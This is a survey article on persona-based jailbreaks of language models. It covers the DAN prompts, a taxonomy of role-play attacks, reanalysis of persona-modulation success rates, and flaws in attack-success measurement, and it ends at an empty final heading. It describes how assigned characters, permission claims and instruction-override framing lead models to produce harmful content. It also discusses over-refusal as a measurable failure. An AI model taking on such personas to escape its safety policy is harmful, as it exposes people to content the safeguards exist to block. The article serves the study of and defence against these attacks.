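# Persona jailbreaks, and whether role assignment also works as a defence

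## What role assignment is and how it meets a model's refusals

Role assignment is an instruction that tells a large language model who it is. The instruction may name a profession (a maths tutor, a court interpreter), a fictional character or only a temperament, and the model then answers as that speaker, or persona, would. Companies that build products on language models assign personas all the time, mostly for ordinary reasons. For example, a tutor should explain a problem before giving away the answer, and a shopkeeper in a fantasy game should not mention that it is software.

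The same kind of instruction can change what a model refuses. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. A model's safety policy is the rule that separates those requests from the rest, whether the developers wrote it down or the model only learned it from examples. A jailbreak is an input written to get an answer the safety policy forbids. Some of the best-known jailbreaks are role assignments, including the "Do Anything Now" prompts that ChatGPT users shared soon after its release. Defenders have tried the reverse, giving models personas that should refuse.

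### One stream of text

A language model continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, points out that models trained for conversation work the same way.

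Before a model can process a conversation, formatting code called the chat template joins the messages into a single sequence. It adds markers to show where each message begins and ends and where it came from. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe a safeguard in this design in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. The boundary markers are special tokens that only the template can produce, so a user who types the same characters gets ordinary text. Models also learn the format during training. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on one layout and warns in its guide to the *harmony response format* that they will not work correctly without it.

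Most templates use four labels. "System" marks the system prompt, which is the instructions that a deployer (whoever builds a product on the model) places before the conversation. "User" marks what the person types, "assistant" marks the model's earlier answers, and "tool" marks the output of other programs, such as a web search.

The labels carry authority as well as origin. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, ranks system messages above those of deployers and deployers' messages above those of users, and gives tool output no authority of its own. (OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and gives deployers a separate "developer" label, but researchers commonly call the deployer's text a system prompt too.)

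Models respond to these labels. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which changing only the label around a passage affected whether a model explicitly flagged an error in it. But wording matters too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a test in which text written in the style of a model's private reasoning registered internally as reasoning almost as strongly without its label (83%) as with it (85%).

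### The two meanings of "role"

In the documentation, "role" usually means a label on a message. OpenAI defines the role field as the message's source, so setting it to "user" doesn't describe anyone's character. In ordinary speech, and in most writing about jailbreaks, a role is a part that somebody plays. The label is a conversational role, the part is a persona, and either can change without the other.

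*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for writing down what goes into a model, lists system, user, assistant and tool as the roles a message can have. It mentions "persona" only as one of the things a system message may contain, along with instructions, tool descriptions and constraints on behaviour.

A persona can also appear under other labels. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) put their attacking personas in the system prompt when they tested GPT-4 and Vicuna. Claude 2 had no system prompt at the time, so they put the same text in the user's message. This changed the persona's conversational role, and with it the authority that the text could carry.

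### Where refusals come from

Pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict a vast body of text, and the resulting base model will continue almost anything. Developers then post-train this model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that they feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate responses more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Some of the responses this process favours are refusals, which decline to do what the request asks, sometimes with a reason or an offer of other help.

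A model generates a refusal by the same process as any other answer. It refuses when the preceding context makes a refusal the likely continuation, and a different context can make another continuation likelier. Companies also add monitoring and other checks around the model, but these are separate from the refusal itself.

OpenAI's written policy lets a persona change the manner of an answer but not the hard rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor deployers can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule prohibits helping someone make a bomb, while a user who asks for a roast at their own expense only sets aside a default against abuse. Personas can set aside defaults too. In the *Model Spec*'s example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

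OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every context in which people will use a model. It adds that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in situations unlike those it was trained on. A request that assigns the model an unusual character is plausibly a case of both problems.

### Why a model takes on a persona at all

In the best-known account, Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue agent as role-playing a character. To turn a base model into a dialogue agent, a company places a short text before the conversation. Like the opening of a play, this text announces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and perhaps gives a few sample lines. The model's task is still to continue the text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation is whatever a speaker of that description would say next.

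The characters come from the training text, where novels, screenplays, interviews and forum threads supply many types and the plots that usually go with them. The script describing a character is short, so the conversation soon adds to that description or overwrites it. This matters for jailbreaks because, as Shanahan and colleagues conclude, a user can coax the agent, deliberately or not, into a part quite different from the one its designers intended.

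They also compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied one part beforehand, because at any moment many characters are compatible with what it has written so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer, then has the software regenerate that last reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Personas work similarly, in that the context narrows the range of likely characters and more context can shift it again.

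The account describes base models, and its authors say it is unclear how later training affects the metaphor. Nearly all the models that people attack and defend have been through that training. Marks and colleagues apply the idea to these models, proposing that pre-training teaches many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the Assistant has a special status among these characters. Post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing their own text, and the paper interprets this ability as recognition of the Assistant in particular.

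In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the internal activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers that stayed in character. They then computed the main directions along which these averages differed. The direction that accounted for the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay towards one end of it, and evaluators, analysts and consultants towards the other. The models' default voice was almost at the far end, on the consultants' side.

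Lu and colleagues found almost identical directions when they ran the answers through the base version of Gemma, so the map of characters probably exists before post-training. They conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this map but "only loosely tethers" it there.

This helps to explain why everyday role assignment causes so little trouble. In Llama, the tutor and interpreter roles are close to the default Assistant. When given a job such as lawyer or researcher, the three models typically took it on but still called themselves language models. Game characters are further from the Assistant. *Character-LLM* (2023) traces attempts to make computer-game characters behave convincingly back to at least 2001. A language model playing such a character has to stop sounding like an assistant to be convincing.

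An assigned persona strongly affects the text a model writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated forum in which models wrote posts under assigned personas. A classifier given a single text identified the correct persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% for guessing. Its accuracy was 50.8% within Gemma's output, 42.7% within Magistral's, and lowest within Qwen's. But a classifier could score well from subject matter and phrasing alone, so the result does not establish that a model adopts a persona's values as well as its voice.

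*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) criticizes researchers' vague use of "persona" and proposes defining it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Of these, values matter most for refusals. If a model that adopts a persona also adopts that speaker's sense of what is acceptable, changing the persona changes what the model will agree to do.

### Counting successes and counting mistakes

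Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a human or automatic grader counts as answered under the attack. The exact definition varies. Shah and colleagues report a "harmful completion rate", the percentage of all the model's responses that their classifier labelled harmful. If a model receives one request three times and answers it once, the rate is 33% when counted by response, but 100% in a study that counts a request as answered after any success. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking how each paper counts successes.

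ASR covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer because the question mentions killing. OpenAI gives an example of a related but milder mistake, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company and the faulty answer requires a discussion of ethics first.

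Refusals can also get in the way of safety research. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tried out seven models to play the human side of sensitive conversations, partly to find one that could stay in the part without frequent refusals and disclaimers.

A made-up example shows why the two measures should be considered together. Three models each receive the same 200 requests: 100 harmful ones, each delivered with a jailbreak, and 100 that are harmless but look suspicious.

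| Model | Harmful requests answered | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Discriminates, with errors | 12 of 100 | 12% | 5 of 100 | 5% |

Of the three models, the one that refuses everything has the best ASR, but nobody could use it. Any defence that simply makes a model more reluctant to answer will move it some way towards refusing everything, and this will look like progress in a paper that reports only ASR.

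### Who assigns roles, and where a defence can put one

An attacker assigns a persona that would comply. A deployer assigns one to suit the product and may not be thinking about safety. A defender assigns one hoping the model will refuse what it should. The defender may be the deployer, the company that trained the model, or a researcher testing the idea. You can't tell which of them wrote the text from its conversational role, such as system or user. Shah and colleagues placed their attacks in the system prompt, where a deployer's instructions normally go, and anyone who uses a model through an API can usually do the same.

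A defender can work in three places. The simplest is the answering model's system prompt, which can describe what the model is (a role-oriented prompt) instead of listing what it must do (a task-oriented prompt). The second is a role-based critic, a separate model call with its own persona that reads the draft answer and either accepts it or sends it back. The third is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can train a safe persona in or try to train an unsafe one out. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) takes the latter approach, with the goal of making a chosen persona hard to call up even when the system prompt explicitly assigns it.

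If one role can switch refusals off, another may be able to strengthen them, and work by Lu and colleagues gives some support for this. When they pushed a model's activations towards the Assistant end of their axis, its harmless behaviour grew firmer, and moving along the axis changed how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded. But they did this by adding numbers to the model's internal state, whereas a defender writing a system prompt has only words, which compete with the attacker's. A defensive role would have to lower ASR against attacks that assign their own roles, without a matching rise in over-refusal.

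## Kinds of persona-based attack

Many jailbreaks alter the request by encoding it, translating it into a rare language or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A persona-based attack can leave the request unchanged and change the role in which the model answers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Intent from Role* that this makes such attacks different from traditional jailbreaks. Other researchers place the boundary differently, partly because attackers often combine a persona with other techniques. Attackers added several of these to the best-known persona attack within weeks.

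### The history of "Do Anything Now"

ChatGPT users invented "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a chatbot character that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced its spread in *Do Anything Now*, using 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 groups, only eleven of which had nine or more prompts.

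The earliest and most widespread group contained the original DAN prompt and its near copies. The first prompt appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. They did little more than name the character and repeat that the rules did not apply to it. A second group, which Shen and colleagues call "Advanced", dates from February 2023. Its prompts also told the model to disregard earlier instructions, claimed that it was running in a special developer mode, and demanded that it invent an answer when it had no real one. They averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the first group.

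The original group stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching the model. When Shen and colleagues tested the ChatGPT version released that November, about 71% of the prompts had an attack success rate below 10%. But the protection depended heavily on the prompts' exact wording. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

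DAN has since become a standard test. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on fine-tuned open models, including DAN and a separate attack labelled "role-play". The attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all five, was between about 7% and 12%, depending on the training method and data.

### Four ways in which the attacks differ

Prompts that use the DAN character differ in many other ways, so it helps to describe a persona attack by four properties that can vary independently: what the persona is, what excuse it gives for answering, where it enters the model's context, and how it was produced.

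The persona may be an unrestricted alter ego of the chatbot, like DAN, a villain, a real person, or a professional whose job seems to justify access to the requested information. Some attacks use characters in a story told within another story, and others assign only a personality trait, such as low agreeableness.

Invented characters may work better than real villains. In early trials reported in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) could not get past the models' safeguards with figures such as Hitler or Pablo Escobar. They had much more success with invented mercenaries, hackers, propagandists and scammers, and obtained dangerous information from GPT-3.5 Turbo for 38 of 40 questions. However, the invented characters also had long biographies, which the researchers added only after the early trials, so the extra detail may explain the difference as well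 as the unfamiliar names.

The second property is the excuse, which makes an answer seem appropriate for the character. The attacker can claim that the rules exempt the character (permission), that the character's job requires an answer (duty), or that the answer is only a line in a story (fiction). The fourth excuse is a changed identity, where the attacker doesn't need to mention rules because a person of this kind would simply answer. Collu and colleagues draw this contrast with DAN themselves. Their biographies never tell the model to ignore its constraints, and the harmful answer follows from staying in character.

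One prompt can give a model several reasons to comply. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) altered parts of a jailbreak that worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Its success rate fell by almost half when they removed the statements that the character was immoral, and by a similar amount when they removed the statements that the character never refused. Changing the character's name made little difference. Identity and permission therefore both contributed, at least in this prompt, which the researchers tested only on requests for misinformation.

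The third property is where the persona enters. An attacker can put it in the system prompt or a single message, build it up over a conversation, or place it in stored memory. Some products apply users' saved custom instructions to every new conversation, so a persona saved there would not need repeating.

In *Persona Attack*, Park, Ju and colleagues (2026) use "memory" to mean the earlier turns of the same conversation, rather than storage of that kind. They tested 60 harmful requests, giving a set of preparatory instructions either step by step or all in one message. The stepwise version avoided a refusal for 95% of requests and the single message for 75%. When only detailed answers counted, the figures were 88% and 63%.

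*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists images among the places where attackers hide instructions from safety filters. The hidden text could assign a persona, but it could equally be a plain request.

People wrote the early personas by hand, and most of these writers were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once. Attackers have since used a second language model to write the persona, or an automated search that generates many candidates and keeps those that lower refusals most. These methods mainly change how much work an attack takes. When Collu and colleagues switched from writing their prompts by hand to having a second model write them, the attack kept the same structure.

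### Known attacks in the grid

DAN is the simplest case, a hand-written alter ego with explicit permission to break the rules. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepInception as building a nested scene of characters and relying on the model's willingness to play them. In Shah and colleagues' persona modulation, a second model proposes a persona likely to comply with the particular request. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses automated search to evolve persona prompts, starting from 35 descriptions of characters in novels and films with the names and backgrounds removed. Sandhan and colleagues' own method, PHISH, uses conversation history to shift a model away from the personality its deployer assigned.

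| Attack | Persona | Excuse | Where it enters | How it is produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | Unrestricted alter ego | Permission | Single message | By hand |
| DeepInception | Characters in nested fiction | Fiction | One message or several turns | By hand, as a template |
| Persona modulation | Profession or personality suited to the request | Changed identity or duty | System prompt, or user's message | By another model |
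| Criminal biographies (Collu and colleagues) | Invented villain | Changed identity | Conversation | By hand or by another model |
| Evolved persona prompts | Unnamed personality | Changed identity | System prompt | By automated search |
| PHISH | Reversed personality traits | Changed identity | Conversation history | From personality-test items |

Unlike the other attacks, PHISH aims to reverse the personality assigned to the model. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, so they add personality-test questions to the user's side of the conversation, with answers opposite to the assigned personality. Sandhan and colleagues then measure how far the model's own test results move, on a scale where 100 means that every targeted trait has moved as far as it can. GPT-4o reached 89.9 on one test and DeepSeek-V3 reached 95.6. This shows that conversation history can replace a persona, but the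 score measures only personality, not whether the model would then answer harmful requests. An agreeable tutor that turns hostile is still a problem for the company that deployed it, even if it never breaks a safety rule.

### A class of its own, or an ingredient

Researchers built the first classifications from prompts that people had posted online. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted 78 of them into three types, which could overlap. "Pretending" prompts change the setting of the conversation, for example through role play, but still aim to get a forbidden question answered. "Attention shifting" prompts turn the request into another task, such as continuing a text, and "privilege escalation" prompts try to lift the restrictions directly. Pretending occurred in 97.4% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in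 6.4%, so most prompts of the other two types must also have involved pretending. Because the pretending category covers all but two of the prompts, it does little to explain why any of them work.

Yu and colleagues sorted their 448 prompts into narrower classes. They counted 141 as role play, where the model takes on a described persona or acts out an imagined scenario, and 218 as "virtual AI simulation", where it imitates an AI system with greater powers, opposite behaviour or a different design. Another 37 were hybrids. Counting any response short of a refusal as a success, they found average success rates of 24% for role play, 27% for simulated AI and 29% for hybrids. These similar rates are weak evidence that a fictional AI and a fictional person are different kinds of attack.

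Giarrusso and colleagues put the two back together. Their taxonomy has seven families, one of which covers impersonation and fictional scenarios, and they tried it out on 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The same device ends up under quite different headings in the three schemes:

| Device | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
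|---|---|---|---|
| Character with described traits | Pretending | Role play | Impersonation and fiction |
| AI model with greater powers | Privilege escalation | Virtual AI simulation | Impersonation and fiction, or privilege escalation if presented as a special mode |
| Claim that the request is for research | Pretending | Disguised intent | Impersonation and fiction |
| Text for the model to continue | Attention shifting | Structured response | Goal conflict |

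The systematisation *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into seven types by their main mechanism, such as using another language model to write the prompts, exploiting the target's output probabilities or spreading the attack over several turns. None of the seven is role-play. DAN falls under "strategy", a type for manipulation devised by people, which also includes persuasion and disguising requests as code. DeepInception is classed as a multi-round attack. Persona modulation would presumably count as LLM-based, because a second model writes the personas. These three attacks all assign a character, but they would then belong to three different types.

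There is good evidence for treating role-play as a component of attacks. It appeared 331 times in the students' combined attacks, more than any other component, but was not among the three techniques they used most often alone. Giarrusso and colleagues themselves describe DAN as a combination of fictional framing and conflicting goals. Zhang and colleagues point out that a persona prompt is not tied to any particular request, so an attacker can add it to almost any other jailbreak. They found that doing so usually made the other jailbreak more successful.

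Li and colleagues argue that persona attacks belong in a separate class because they require a different defence. A filter that recognises encoded or reworded requests won't catch a request in plain language, and the persona may look harmless. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, in which users asked ChatGPT to play a character. This difference remains even if most attackers mix their methods. It supports treating the persona as one of several properties an attack may have, and testing it separately.

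Published success rates for "role-play" are hard to interpret for the same reason. Techniques in the impersonation family succeeded in 15.1% of the conversations where they occurred, compared with 14.4% for persuasion and 6.4% where students used no technique. But most conversations had several labels, so the 15.1% includes the effect of any other techniques the student used.

### Where the family ends

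Fiction and personas overlap but are not the same. An attacker can ask for a story in which someone explains a crime, without asking the model to adopt a persona. Giarrusso and colleagues call this fictional framing and list it separately from role play within the same family. Zhang and colleagues' evolved prompts assign a personality without any story.

Persona attacks differ from persuasion attacks in who takes the role. A user who claims to be a doctor is trying to persuade the model, whereas a user who tells the model that it is a doctor is assigning a persona. Both use a doctor's authority. *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (2025) combines the two approaches by using a persona to prepare the model for persuasion. Its experiments gave GPT-4 eleven personality contexts and tried a range of manipulation strategies on each. The strategies' effects varied with the personality. Gaslighting,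 for instance, worked well on a highly neurotic persona.

Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that a model processes for someone other than the attacker, such as a web page or an email. The term refers to how the attacker's text reaches the model, whereas "jailbreak" refers to the attacker's goal. A persona could arrive by injection, and Sandhan and colleagues mention a compromised integration as one way to plant personality cues. But researchers use the terms loosely. Shen and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to a sentence inside a jailbreak that tells the model to ignore earlier instructions, and *SoK* (2024), an earlier survey with the same short title as Xu and colleagues', classes jailbreaking as one type of "prompt hacking".

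Another technique is to give text more authority by imitating a conversational role, for example by writing a user message so that part of it looks like a system instruction or the model's own earlier reply. Giarrusso and colleagues' "prefix injection" works this way, and Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that adds the beginning of a compliant answer to the user's prompt. These attacks misrepresent who wrote a passage without giving the model a new character. PHISH comes closer to doing both, since its ready-made answers look like the model's own descriptions of itself and imply a personality.

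The second technique is to format text as a policy file, with the fields and headings of a configuration document, so that a user's words look like rules from whoever runs the system. Giarrusso and colleagues have no exact category for this. Their nearest are "typographical authority simulation", which covers capital letters and other visual signs of command, and the embedding of instructions in structured data. A policy-style text includes a persona only if one of its entries assigns the model an identity. Otherwise it imitates a source of rules without changing the model's identity. Park and colleagues' attack combines a persona with formatting, asking the model to imitate another language model and fixing a format for later questions and answers. Despite the name *Persona Attack*, they attribute much of its success to the fixed set of response categories, so it is doubtful how much the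 persona contributes.

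## What the persona modulation experiments measured

Shah and colleagues published their persona modulation experiments in November 2023, using models that are now several generations old. The results are still worth examining, partly because other researchers have reused the prompts on newer models. The main finding was that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 185 times as often with a persona as without one. Several of the requests gave the model little reason to refuse, so this figure is not simply a measure of how often a persona overcomes a refusal.

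### The design

Shah and colleagues divide the attack into four stages. An attacker chooses a category of harm (for example, disinformation campaigns), then a request within that category, then a persona likely to comply with it, and finally a role instruction that tells the model to be that persona. The researchers wrote the 43 categories, based on OpenAI's usage policies, and GPT-4 generated one request per category, five personas per request and three role instructions per persona. They sampled three completions (answers) for each instruction, which makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 completions per category and 1,935 per model.

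GPT-4 was also the main target. The researchers sent the same requests and role instructions to Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B to see whether prompts written by one model would work on others. They kept every completion instead of picking the best ones, which makes their averages easier to interpret than those in many jailbreak papers. They also left out the moderation filters that a company could add, so the results describe the models alone.

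| Model | Harmful without persona | Harmful with persona | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | 42.25 | 185 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 59.63 | 44 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 35.69 | 156 |

At one point the paper's running text swaps the persona rates of Claude 2 and Vicuna. The figures given here match both the abstract and the results tables. The text later calls Vicuna the least vulnerable of the three models, which is true only if the tables are right.

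### The factor of 185

Shah and colleagues sampled only 20 completions per category without a persona, or 860 in all, so the 0.23% rate represents two harmful completions. One more would have reduced the factor from 185 to about 122, and one fewer would have raised it to about 365. If the 860 completions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 0.03% to 0.84%, which corresponds to a factor between about 50 and 1,500. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the completions are repeated answers to only 43 requests and so are not independent.

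The ratio also ranks the models misleadingly. Claude 2 gave harmful answers most often under a persona but has the smallest ratio, because 12 of its 860 answers without a persona were harmful, compared with two for each of the other models. The difference in percentage points is a better summary because it hardly changes if the baseline moves by one or two completions. The differences range from 36 to 60 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

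### What the requests asked for

Many of the published examples do not fit the paper's description of the requests as ones that a model would decline by default. The prompts GPT-4 wrote include a question about how someone might spread their perspective widely (for disinformation), a request to describe the roles of men and women in society (for sexism), and a request to describe a person interacting with an animal (for animal abuse). A model with no persona can answer all of these helpfully and harmlessly. Such answers count towards the 99.77% of GPT-4's baseline completions that the grader did not label harmful, so the baseline does not show how often GPT-4 refused.

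In these cases the persona supplied the harmful opinion as well as removing the refusal. When asked about men and women, Claude 2 argued in its assigned persona that men are natural leaders and that women belong in the home, though nothing in the question called for that view. Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. GPT-4's safeguards kept it from writing very explicit requests, and some of the requests didn't fit their category. The request in the category of advocating genocide, for example, was for thoughts on population control methods.

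This helps to explain which categories scored highest. The paper describes the attack as particularly effective for xenophobia (96.3% on average across the three models), disinformation (83.0%) and sexism (80.7%). In these categories, expressing an attitude is enough to produce harmful content, so a persona with that attitude will produce it in reply to almost any question on the subject. The same is true of supporting child labour (85.9%) and promoting cult behaviour (84.4%). Rates were much lower for computer malware (10.4%), doxing (11.1%) and theft (3.0%), where a bad attitude alone is less likely to count as harmful. The pattern has exceptions, such as insider trading (71.1%). Each category was also tested with only one request, so the effect of the category can't be separated from the effect of that request's wording.

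Lu and colleagues' activation experiments, which took their persona prompts from the same dataset, provide some independent support for this reading. Pushing the models towards the default Assistant cut harmful answers sharply, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still answered the question, but harmlessly. For instance, when Llama 3.3 70B was given an extremist persona and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. The harm in many of the original answers evidently came from the persona's point of view, since the model could answer the same questions harmlessly. This does not apply to the whole dataset, which also contains questions that are harmful on their face, including one about ransomware.

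The abstract of the 2023 paper also mentions detailed instructions for making methamphetamine, building a bomb and laundering money. These instructions came from a different version of the attack, in which a person edited GPT-4's output at each stage and continued the conversation with the target. The researchers present them as selected demonstrations and give no success rate. The 42.48% figure comes from the fully automated version, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 gave instructions like these.

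### Errors in the grading

GPT-4 itself acted as a content moderator, grading each completion on whether it contained any harmful content related to the category. Shah and colleagues checked the grader against 300 completions they had labelled themselves, 120 as harmful and 180 as harmless. Of the completions the grader labelled harmful, 91% were also harmful by the researchers' labels (its precision), but it found only 66% of the harmful ones (its recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76%.

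On balance, these errors make the attack look weaker than it was. If the same error rates held for GPT-4's persona answers, the true harmful rate would be about 59% (42.48 × 0.91 ÷ 0.66). The same correction gives about 84% for Claude 2 and 50% for Vicuna.

Shah and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, which is probably correct but not certain. A precision of 91% implies that the grader wrongly flagged about eight of the 180 harmless completions, or 4%. At that rate it would have flagged nearly 40 of GPT-4's 860 baseline completions, but it flagged only two. Most of the false alarms therefore probably came from persona answers, perhaps because an aggressive voice can make harmless content sound harmful. That would inflate the persona rate but barely change the baseline. Missed cases still outnumbered false alarms by about five to one in the sample, so the true rate is probably higher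 than the published one, though the corrected figures are rough.

The grader also did not measure how useful an answer would be to someone who wanted to cause harm, so a paragraph of bigotry and a workable plan for fraud each counted once. The researchers note that a better measure would account for whether the same information is hard to find with a search engine.

### Removing refusals without adding harm

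Zhang and colleagues got almost the opposite result in 2025 with their evolved persona prompts. They report that these prompts cut refusal rates by 50–70% across several models, and raised success rates by 10–20% when combined with other attacks. Their tables show that both ranges are in percentage points.

The effect was even larger on the models the prompts were developed for. The table gives the results for GPT-4o on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. "Persuasion" here means an existing attack that rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal.

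| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Refused | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Request with persona | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Persuasion | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Persuasion with persona | 0.8% | 71.2% |

With the persona alone, GPT-4o nearly stopped refusing but produced hardly any more harmful content. Instead, it deflected the requests, giving neither an explicit refusal nor the harmful material. This is less surprising given that the researchers had selected the personas for low refusal rates. They suggest that the persona weakens refusal, making the model more vulnerable to other attacks used with it. Most of the results from combining the persona with other attacks fit this explanation, but on a second set of 1,200 prompts, adding the persona to one existing attack on GPT-4o reduced the attack's success rate from 43.1% to 40.7%.

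The prompts also worked less well on some other models. A persona developed on GPT-4o-mini only reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on the AdvBench requests from 99.6% to 87.5%.

The two studies show that refusing less and producing harmful text are separate outcomes. Shah and colleagues' personas made models produce harmful text in reply to questions that often contained little to refuse. With Zhang and colleagues' personas, models stopped refusing plainly harmful requests but mostly did not produce harmful text until the researchers added a second attack.

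### Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

Some papers count any answer without a refusal as a success. Park and colleagues report that their attack succeeded on 440 of the 520 AdvBench requests, or 85%, and they counted an answer as a failure if it contained a refusal phrase. Zhang and colleagues' persona alone would score 99% against GPT-4o on the same requests if every answer without a refusal counted as a success, but it scores 4.4% when only answers with harmful content count. The 85% figure does not measure how many of Park and colleagues' answers contained harmful content.

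*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of grader changes an attack's measured success rate. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests, and graded the results with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, but only 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English. DeepInception, the attack built on nested fiction, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model, so the graders differ in more than strictness.

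The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. In their tests on Vicuna-7B, an attack that reworded the request had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for DeepInception. After they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewording attack's was 16%. They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, and the language-model grader found at least one success for half of the requests. An attack that gets many attempts should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets the same number.

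In Shah and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-4 gave at least one harmful completion for 37 of the 43 requests, so counting requests instead of completions would have raised the harmful rate from 42.48% to 86%. The baseline would have been one or two requests out of 43, depending on whether its two harmful completions answered the same request, and the increase would have been at most 37-fold instead of 185-fold.

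Shah and colleagues graded only the first message after the request, so their test would miss any change later in the conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona initially followed harmful requests more often than the same models without one, but moved back towards the ordinary refusal rate as the conversation went on.

*ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreak rates of 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model faced only five conversations, so the difference is a single conversation, which is too small to support much of a comparison. The language model that generated the attacks also refused to produce three of those intended for Gemini, which may have made Gemini look safer than it is.

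Success rates also don't measure the quality of the output the attacker gets. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that 28 jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6. Equal success rates on the two models would therefore represent different risks. Even so, 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed for *SoK* evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

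### Tests on newer models

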